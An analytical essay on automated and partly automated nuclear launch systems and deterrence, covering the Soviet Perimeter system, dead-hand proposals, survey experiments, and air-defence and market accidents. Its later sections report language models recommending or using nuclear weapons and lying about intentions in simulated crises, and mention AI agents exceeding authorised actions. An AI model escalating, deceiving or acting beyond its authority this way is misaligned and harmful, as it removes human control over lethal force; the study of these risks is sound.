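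India said nothing publicly until 11 March, after Pakistan had reported the incident. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) gives India's first explanation, a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the air force blamed human error and dismissed three officers. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missiles were being readied for a road convoy and that the convoy commander had not made sure the firing connectors were unplugged. Pakistan called the inquiry unsatisfactory. Writing for another Pakistani institute, Kazmi argued that the launch was either careless or deliberate, not a true accident.

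Pakistan's restraint is evidence that its forces were not on a hair trigger in peacetime, which fits what its officials say. But it was responding to a single missile that arrived in a quiet week and destroyed nothing of military value, so it could wait for an explanation. In February 2019 Pakistan was expecting Indian missiles, and in May 2025 India was firing the BrahMos at Pakistani air bases. An accidental launch at either time would have looked like part of an attack, and Pakistan would have had little reason to believe an apology two days later. Even then, its first response would probably have been conventional.

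Accidents of this kind would also become more likely in a crisis, because crews would move missiles more often. Suppose that crews make such a mistake once in every 10,000 convoy movements. With 100 movements a year, the chance of an accidental launch is about 1% a year. With 1,000 movements during a crisis lasting a few weeks, it is nearly 10%. Crews may take more care in a crisis, but they will also be more tired.

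The missile India launched by accident was one it uses for conventional strikes. India had not loosened its control of nuclear weapons, and strict control of warheads would not have prevented the launch. Pakistan had done nothing to cause the accident and could not have avoided it by conceding a dispute, so the launch endangered both countries without giving India any leverage.

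## Is a threat more believable when a machine carries it out?

Pre-delegation only moves the human veto to someone else, so Powell's objection applies to a Pakistani brigadier as much as to a president. A machine that launched whenever its sensors detected certain conditions would seem to escape the objection, because nobody would have to decide to launch. No government has admitted to building a fully automatic one. The nearest known case is the Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

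### How Perimeter worked

Much of the public detail about Perimeter comes from *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a Wired article that drew on long interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. The system stayed semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.

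IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduces Thompson's account of what came next. If the links worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, since someone who could order a counterattack was presumably still alive. If the links were dead, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a bunker deep underground, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old officer fresh from military academy. If that person decided to retaliate, Perimeter would fire command missiles that broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, whose silos could open even if their crews were dead.

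People therefore had to switch the system on at the beginning and give the order at the end, while the equipment handled the step between. Eisenhower's commanders would have had to judge for themselves whether they had lost touch with the president, but the officer in the bunker would receive his authority automatically.

Accounts differ on whether the officer was necessary. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, thought interviews about the system left open the possibility that it could launch the whole arsenal by itself. RAND analysts described it as allowing a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership, which could be true with or without the officer. Thompson's account is probably more reliable because he had spoken at length to a man from the rocket forces, but outsiders can't inspect the bunker to check. If he is right, an enemy who knew the design could still have hoped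 that the officer would refuse to launch.

### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

The Soviet government did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. The system made retaliation after an attack more likely, but it could not change an American president's estimate of that likelihood if he had never heard of it. Dr. Strangelove complains about the same kind of secrecy in Kubrick's film, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from his complaint. Perimeter also added some danger, and RAND counted a false indication of attack by the system among three ways a nuclear war might start inadvertently.

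Thompson gave three reasons for the silence in an extract in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The Soviets were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. Two of Thompson's sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, explained this self-deterrence in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said that leaders who were sure they could hit back later would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

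Suppose a Soviet leader rates a nuclear war at −60 if his forces get to fire and −100 if the Americans destroy them first. Launching on a warning gives him −60 whether or not the warning is true. Waiting gives him −100 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so launching is better if he thinks the warning is more than 60% likely to be true. If Perimeter guarantees retaliation, waiting gives him −60 at worst, so he gains nothing by launching before he is certain.

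This explanation makes the builders look wise, so it calls for some caution. But it does explain the secrecy, since a system meant to calm Soviet leaders could do so without the Americans knowing about it.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, claim that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, the system did give Moscow some advantage, but only after the Americans knew about it. It is unclear how widely American officials knew of the system. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that experts had written about Perimeter since the early 1990s. Yet when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, who had run the CIA from 1993 to 1995, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

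Even if Moscow had publicized Perimeter widely, the system would have strengthened only the Soviet threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which was already the easiest nuclear threat to believe. It would not have convinced anyone that Moscow would start a nuclear war over Berlin.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, wanted the United States to consider automation because they thought new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, and a stealthy cruise missile might escape detection for most of its flight.

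They proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An artificial intelligence system would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it, and order the launch. This goes further than Perimeter, which handed over authority only after contact with the leadership had failed. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

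Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They also discussed building forces better able to survive a first strike, having the United States attack first if it had intelligence that an enemy was about to strike, and putting missiles close to Russia and China to push them into arms control. They conceded that artificial intelligence often fails, and that it could not learn about nuclear war by repetition, the way a program had learned to play the board game Go.

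About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the design more fully in *America Needs a Dead Hand more than Ever*. A new president would meet with advisers in peacetime, study possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president the option closest to the one chosen in advance. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary.

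Switching to automatic is a much smaller decision than starting a war, and the adversary would know about it, so this version is closer to Schelling's threat than Perimeter was. It would still deter only a nuclear strike on the United States. If an adversary already expects a 95% chance of retaliation, raising it to 99% gives him little extra reason to hold back. Meanwhile, every false alarm would reach a machine that can fire. The proposal makes more sense if a surprise attack could leave the United States unable to reply.

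O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that Russia's new weapons did not justify giving a computer the power to launch. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give a president more time. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines were already a danger throughout the later Cold War. In his view, Russia was building its new weapons to get past American missile defences, not to destroy the American command system. American submarines at sea would survive an attack, and they could carry a letter telling their captains what to do if the government had been destroyed. He also suggested using mobile command posts and restoring in-flight refuelling to the president's aircraft, which would give the president hours more without automating the launch.

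O'Brien accepted automation for sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. He objected to letting a computer act on such information. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the networks that carry the real data, whereas a Go program always has accurate information about the board.

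Lowther and McGiffin's later design partly addresses this. Several different algorithms would assess each piece of evidence, and a person would step in if they disagreed. That should reduce false alarms if the algorithms make different mistakes. But if each of three algorithms independently recognised a real attack 95% of the time, all three would recognise it only about 86% of the time (0.95³). In about one attack in seven, the system would have to wait for the president, even though it would be built because the president could be too slow. This is the always/never problem again, and the designers of an automatic launch system would have to settle it in the programming before a crisis.

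The two sides also disagree about whether the machine would be making the decision. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the original proposal as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the president has already chosen the response. But he chose it for an attack he imagined years earlier, and the system would have to determine whether that attack was happening. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced this question when a warning system reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged the report to be false.

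### Estonia, 2030

Automation might be more useful to an aggressor than to a defender. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contrast Perimeter's defensive purpose with a case in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. NATO governments have good reason to doubt that a Russian leader would invite nuclear retaliation for the sake of Estonia, so this is the kind of threat that Schelling's theory was supposed to make believable.

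Schwartz and Horowitz had already tested such a case with survey experiments in Britain, published in January as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They reasoned that a computer will launch when its conditions are met, however ruinous the result, unless its programmers make it weigh the consequences. Announcing such a system should therefore work like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. They expected people to think nuclear use more likely and to be more willing to back down. They also expected people to fear accidents more, see Russia as more dangerous, and support military spending more and nuclear disarmament less.

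Their respondents read about a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because the United States, China, Britain and France have to some degree promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and Russia has not.

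One group read that Putin would make the final decision and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed he had given the order. The other group read that a computer would make the final decision, that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that the agencies had confirmed the system was on. Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said how much they supported Britain joining the strikes.

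Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times, twice with members of the public and once with Members of Parliament (MPs). For the second public sample, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override, and they kept this milder wording for the MPs. Each member of the public read about either Putin or the computer. Because there were only 117 MPs, each MP read both versions, in random order.

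| Effect of automation | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | Up 12.3 points | Up | About 39% either way |
| Support for striking anyway | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

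Among the 800 citizens, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line when a computer would respond, compared with 10.9% when Putin would. Even so, in each version, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation made no significant difference to their fear of Russia or their views on military spending and disarmament, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already moved these about as far as it could.

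In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise these results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the 2023 survey supports both claims. In the larger public survey, automation made the threat more believable without clearly changing what people wanted to do. It made the MPs more willing to back down, but they didn't clearly find the threat more believable.

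### More fear of war and more fear of accidents

The two questions about nuclear use correspond closely to the conditional risk, *q*, and the background risk, *p*. Among the 800 citizens, automation raised the perceived *q* by 12.3 points and the perceived *p* by slightly more, so the gap between them hardly changed, and if anything shrank. By the earlier arithmetic, automation should not have made these citizens more willing to back down, but they were more willing.

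Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may make a target give way. Giving way for that reason could make sense, but only if respondents expected Putin to switch the system off once NATO backed down and the crisis ended. The survey asked about accidents that might happen even if NATO stayed within the red line, but not how long the danger would last.

People may also have answered out of dread of the whole situation, without comparing risks. If real leaders do the same, a threatener could gain from a danger that compliance would not reduce. That would help an aggressor in the short run but leave everyone, including him, exposed to accidents.

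### Why did the MPs back down?

MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39.1% when a computer would. Their estimates of accidental use were 26.3% and 28.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All these estimates are high. With Putin deciding, they imply that crossing the red line would raise the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. An MP who accepted them and still wanted to defend Estonia would have to think that abandoning it was at least about an eighth as bad as a nuclear strike. Many MPs evidently thought so, or did not fully believe their own estimates.

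The MPs' support for Britain crossing the red line was about nine points lower when a computer would respond. This is puzzling because they thought the computer was no more likely to launch than Putin.

The first of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations is that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person who can't rule out an infinite loss does best to avoid any chance of it. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the MPs also thought there was a 38.5% chance that Putin would launch, and an infinite loss would outweigh everything else in that case too. Ellsberg's later work on choice is a better parallel. It showed that many people avoid a bet with unknown odds even when a bet with known odds is no better. MPs who disliked unknown odds could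 back away from the computer even if their best guess of the chance of a launch was the same for both. Nobody asked the MPs how confident they were in their estimates, so this remains a guess.

The other explanation is that an unprecedented machine would give MPs an excuse to offer voters. A politician who abandons an ally because Putin made another threat looks weak, but one who does so because a computer is about to launch can claim that the situation has changed. This would matter for compellence, in which the target has to give way in public. It would also mean that automation worked by making surrender easier to excuse, without increasing the perceived risk. Other novelties could provide the same excuse, and it might be less convincing after one use.

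The result may also be partly luck. Nine per cent of the 117 MPs is only about ten people. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in fifty. But Schwartz and Horowitz tested three outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by chance at the usual 5% level to up to about 14%. Showing each MP both versions may also have encouraged some to give different answers, though they cite research that finds such effects to be small.

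Making an explicit nuclear threat swayed the MPs more than automating it did. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in their 2025 draft that the MPs also read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without an explicit nuclear threat. In that version, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. The explicit threat moved them 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and automating it moved them another 0.18.

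### What a survey can't settle

People who support an air strike in a questionnaire face no consequences for doing so. A prime minister in this crisis would hear from advisers, allies and Estonian leaders, and could ask Moscow what it wanted. Most MPs would not make the decision, although a government that expected Parliament to oppose fighting might hesitate. The questionnaire also covers only one scenario, with a British audience and a Russian leader who has made many nuclear threats and carried out none. Automation might matter more, or less, to a government that had never heard such threats.

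In the surveys, intelligence agencies also confirm that the machine is on, which removes a doubt that would be central in reality. Schwartz and Horowitz did this to compare strong versions of both threats, and they acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the automated one.

The experiments also don't test whether Putin would want such a system. In the scenario, a Russian radar operator's mistake about a NATO aircraft could start a nuclear war that Putin did not want. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that leaders may be reluctant to give up that much control. The MPs' answers make the system look less worthwhile for him, since it did not make them think his threat was more likely to be carried out.

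The most important gap for partial automation is that no respondent read about a machine that a person could stop. The 2023 wording gave the computer the final decision. The milder wording did not specify whether a person could intervene, so some respondents may have imagined a machine that a Russian officer could stop and others one that nobody could. In their draft, Schwartz and Horowitz proposed testing different degrees of automation, including systems that automate only early warning or targeting.

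One could add a group who read that Putin has five minutes to cancel the launch. If this group responded much like those who read about the fully automatic system, a state could keep a veto and still have most of the threat's effect. They might instead expect Putin to cancel, in which case the machine would make the threat no more believable than his word alone. Or they might expect him to cancel a launch after a NATO strike but worry that he would fail to cancel one set off by a false alarm in the middle of the night. The machine would then make them more afraid of an accident but no more afraid to defend Estonia.

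## Does partial automation create useful risk or only accidents?

A partly automated system is useful as a threat only if it raises the conditional risk, *q*, by more than it raises the background risk, *p*, and its owner can switch it off once the rival gives way.

States have built or might build four kinds of system that could meet this test: a system that acts unless somebody stops it, a defensive weapon with wide permission to fire, an arrangement that passes authority down the chain of command when communications fail, and a trained system that its owner can't fully predict. No nuclear system has started a war by accident, so the evidence comes mostly from air defence, a stock-market crash and simulations.

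### Acting unless somebody stops it

The Russian computer in the Estonian scenario might give Putin a fixed time to cancel a launch. A NATO strike would start the countdown, so the danger would depend on what NATO does, but a false alarm would start it too. The veto would make the threat more useful only if Putin were more likely to cancel after a false alarm than after a real attack, and telling the two apart takes time.

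Suppose one false alarm occurs during the crisis. With an hour to check, he might cancel 99.9% of the time after a false alarm and 98% of the time after a real attack, because he doesn't want a nuclear war. Then *p* is 0.1% and *q* is about 2.1%, which, on the earlier figures, is enough to make the target yield. With one minute, he can't tell the two apart and might fail to cancel 10% of the time in either case. Now *q* is 19%, but *p* is 10%, far more than the threatener should accept. A shorter window makes the threat more frightening, but much of the extra danger exists whether or not NATO attacks.

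The longer window works only if NATO believes that Putin would let a real launch go ahead one time in fifty. He could easily switch the system off after NATO backs down, since he controls it.

In 2003 Patriot, an automated American air-defence system, shot down a British aircraft. A report from CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes Patriot as one of the first American weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined this shootdown and another, of an American fighter. Three airmen died in the two incidents. The software classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

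The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the software. This makes sense under heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to check each target, but in 30 days they faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, but friendly aircraft made up 18% of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, a figure consistent with two of eleven. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended operating the system manually.

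These accidents gave the United States no leverage over Iraq, because the people in danger were its own pilots and its allies'.

### The sale that nobody stopped

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when people have a veto and don't use it. At 2:32 p.m. an American mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, so its sales raised the volume and made it sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, added to the volume by passing contracts among themselves.

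People had set the program to ignore price and time. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size, which traders did partly by hand, had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The CFTC and SEC's official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), found that share indices, already down that day, fell another 5% or 6% within minutes and then rebounded.

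Another automated system, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, interrupted the fall at 2:45:28 by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported, but by then there were enough buyers.

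Automation is safer when the automatic step is a pause. Markets can arrange this because an exchange has authority over all the traders and can halt them at once. No such authority exists over two nuclear rivals, so a state that paused its own forces would have to trust the other side to pause too. The crash was also unrelated to anyone's demands, so a similar failure in a confrontation would be entirely background risk.

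### Wide permission to fire

A warship ordered to fire on anything that looks threatening creates a danger that the rival can partly control by keeping its forces away. That is close to what Schelling had in mind. But fishermen and airline crews also come near warships and may know nothing about the dispute.

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with missiles in the Persian Gulf. Washington then told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attack before firing, and warned pilots to identify themselves. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

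The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that it "performed as designed". Its designers had left people to identify the type of aircraft, and the crew got this wrong. An operator reported an F-14 fighter after picking up a military identification signal. The signal may have come from another plane, because his equipment did not follow the airliner unless he adjusted it by hand. Others told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending when it was climbing. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

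Time's account of the leaked findings, which put the blame on the men and not the machines, is too simple. Crowe himself recommended showing on the main display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and making it easier for a captain to pick out crucial information. A system can collect accurate data and still present it in a way that tired or frightened people misread.

Crowe also argued that Iran bore the main responsibility, because its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into the fighting. The Pentagon was judging its own officers, but he was right that fighting nearby made the mistake more likely. Iran could therefore have reduced the danger to the airliner by keeping its gunboats away, and Washington could have reduced it further by tightening the rules or moving the ship. Even without any fighting, a nervous crew would still have posed some danger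 to flights.

Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think the shootdown helped convince its leaders that the United States was about to enter the war, although Iran was also losing on the battlefield. If they are right, the accident gave Washington leverage because Iranian leaders thought it was deliberate. A similar mistake between nuclear powers could just as easily persuade the other side to fire back.

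### Authority that passes down when contact fails

Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders both transferred authority to use nuclear weapons when the leadership could not be reached. The danger therefore comes mainly from an attack on the capital or the command system. This does much less to deter a rival with smaller aims. If Russian troops occupied an Estonian town and left NATO's communications alone, such an arrangement would not transfer any authority.

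Contact can also fail without an attack. In 2003 some Patriot batteries had only weak links to their own battalion headquarters. The Defense Science Board thought that American forces tended to assume they had communications that were "simply not there". A system that treated every broken link as a sign of attack would be extremely dangerous.

Perimeter's designers reduced this risk by also requiring signs of a nuclear explosion. Suppose that each day the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting an explosion and the links have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the faults are independent, both happen on the same day about once in a million days, which means a chance of about 1% over thirty years of continuous operation. But one event, such as a fire at an ammunition depot near a main cable, could cause both. The officer in the bunker would still have to order the launch, and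 Perimeter was meant to stay mostly dormant outside crises, so the real risk may have been much lower.

The harder problem is stopping a launch once the rival gives way. If the rival has destroyed the communication links, the officer has authority to launch and nobody can tell him that the crisis is over, so he may launch an hour after the other side has agreed to everything. A conventional war makes this worse, since each side will want to bomb the other's radars and communications for ordinary military reasons.

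### A system its owner cannot predict

A learned system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, not from rules its designers write for each situation. If such a system controlled some step towards using force, even its owner would be unsure what it would do. Schelling's kind of threat requires that uncertainty, but it also requires the danger to rise when the rival defies the threat, and nothing in the training guarantees that.

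Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested what affects such choices. They gave eight language models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked each model to recommend an option from a fixed list, repeating each question five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. Depending on the model, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

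Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random. An owner could turn it down to make answers to the same question more alike, but that would not show how a model responds to a new question. Jensen and colleagues also cite a test in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A rival can't make itself safer by complying if the risk depends on the language of the prompt.

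An owner can disconnect a learned system as long as it acts only through channels the owner controls. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond what people had authorised. The more freedom such a system has to surprise its owner, the less sure the owner can be of switching it off when the rival yields.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

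*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a study that put five language models in charge of imaginary countries and let them play out whole crises. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the simulation closest to Schelling's theory. In his *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

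Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a player took an action at the nuclear level, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of raising that action by one to three steps. The chance depended on how high the player itself had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only that player learned that the escalation was an accident. Ten such actions give a 40% chance of at least one accident at 5% each, and 80% at 15% each, so the accidents in 86% of the games are unsurprising.

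At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice, by raising GPT-5.2's choices of a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two wars as GPT-5.2's choice, which the rest of the paper contradicts.) After the 268 nuclear-level actions where Payne could observe what came next, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No player chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

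The game is a poor test of Schelling's theory, so it is only weak evidence against him that danger seldom made anyone back down. An opponent saw only the higher action and could not tell that chance had played a part, so the game tested how models respond to escalation that looks deliberate. The player who escalated further usually gained territory, and mutual destruction followed only if both chose full nuclear war in the same turn, whereas a real opponent with a second-strike capability could reply minutes later. Some scenarios also told the players that backing down would be disastrous, and one said that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the study of Japanese prompts, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate.

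The models also faced no real consequences. Their choices don't show how a frightened president would respond to a machine, or how a model would behave inside a real command system. The games can't measure accident rates either, because Payne chose the 5% to 15% rates himself. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

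The games are more useful as a warning about testing. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it won three quarters of its games, and the highest action it typically took in a game rose from deploying tactical weapons to threatening or preparing strategic nuclear strikes. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects, but an owner who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would still have badly misjudged it.

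Opponents also misjudged GPT-5.2. In the same turn that GPT-5.2 struck, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats. This unpredictability helped GPT-5.2 surprise an opponent but did not deter one, because the opponent expected restraint.

### What 300 clean trials prove

One of these systems may never fail in testing and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians use as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%, and the tests have ruled out only higher rates.

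After 300 clean trials, the background risk could still be almost as large as the conditional risk of just over 1% that was enough to make the target yield in the earlier illustration. As calculated earlier, keeping the danger to 1% over thirty years requires a yearly risk of about one in 3,000. Demonstrating that rate takes about 9,000 clean trials if the system has to assess one alarm a year, and about 900,000 if it has to assess 100.

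Patriot's record shows how easily a small test can miss rare errors. Two shootdowns in 41,000 friendly flights is about one in 20,000. A trial with 300 friendly flights would have had a 98.5% chance of seeing no shootdowns, and ruling out a rate that low would have taken some 60,000 flights without one. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a battery, so the rate for those that did was higher.

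The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Replaying the same recorded alarm 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers but based their statistics on the scenarios, because answers to the same scenario tend to be similar. If a model had never chosen a nuclear option in any of their 76 escalation scenarios, the upper bound on how often it would choose one would have been about 4%. In a real crisis, an enemy would also try to deceive the system, and the count of trials has to restart after each software update.

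A record without failures is even less help in setting *q*, because the owner needs to know that the risk is high enough as well as low enough, and showing that it is high enough takes some failures. If a system let a simulated launch go ahead in three of 100 realistic trials, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, the target would ignore the threat, and if it were 8.5%, the owner would do better not to make it.

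The owner could avoid part of this problem by building the chance in on purpose, like the wheel in Schelling's roulette box. Each time the system detected an attack, a random number generator could allow a launch with a probability of 2%, a figure the owner would know exactly. False alarms would also do less harm. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% a year, the chance of a launch caused by one would be about 0.1% a year. But the owner would have to allow for faults that bypass the generator. After 300 clean trials, the chance of such a fault on each use could still be as high as 1%, half the risk the owner had chosen.

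## Can a rival see the risk and judge its size?

An owner who sets a random number generator to 2% knows the odds, but the rival decides whether to give way based on its own estimate. Schelling mostly assumed that a target would recognise the danger. That was reasonable for garrisons and armoured columns. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea in 1949, Kim could say roughly how many American soldiers were there.

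Automation is harder to observe because the same equipment can work in different modes. Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun called Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an operator facing too many missiles can switch on an algorithm that finds and hits them. The gun looks much the same in a photograph either way, and the crew could change the setting a minute after a spy reported it.

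An article in Communications of the ACM describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to many weapons, and predicts that states will hide its use. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because investigators can prove afterwards that somebody used one.

Michael Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, it focuses on two features of these weapons: they can act faster, and people may have less control over what they do. A rival can't reliably observe either feature from outside. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* repeats Horowitz's warning that arms control for such weapons would be "extremely hard to verify" by traditional techniques, which mostly involve counting objects such as missiles and silos.

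### What the rival has to work out

A rival has to estimate whether the system is on, how it would behave if provoked, and whether a person could still stop it.

A rival has some reason to doubt any claim that the system is on. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders want to keep control of escalation and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have strong incentives not to hand a nuclear decision to a machine. He expects the temptation to be greater for states that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike, and names North Korea and possibly Pakistan. Autocrats may also favor machines because they distrust their soldiers. The same claim could therefore be more believable from North Korea than from the United States. It is also less believable in a minor dispute, because a leader is unlikely to take such a risk over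 one.

The rival also doesn't know which signals the sensors respond to or how strong those signals must be. Even the owner may not know how the system would behave in a real crisis, but the rival may know some things the owner doesn't. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, lists cyberattacks before launch and corrupted training data among the ways an automated command system could fail. A rival that has secretly broken into the system may think it can prevent a launch. It will then estimate a much lower risk than the owner does, and the owner can't correct that estimate without knowing about the break-in.

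Outsiders have found it especially hard to tell whether a person can stop a system. Accounts of Perimeter disagree about whether it needed the officer in the bunker and, according to Horowitz, about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

The rival also has to guess whether the operators would use a veto if they had one. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology. In the first, people trust it more than they should, and operators may let a mistaken machine fire. In the second, perhaps after an accident, they trust it too little and may override a correct warning. In the third, their trust roughly matches how well it works. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it. If he is right about these periods, the same cancel button could be a weak veto one year and a strong one a few years later.

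### A real danger that the rival doesn't believe in

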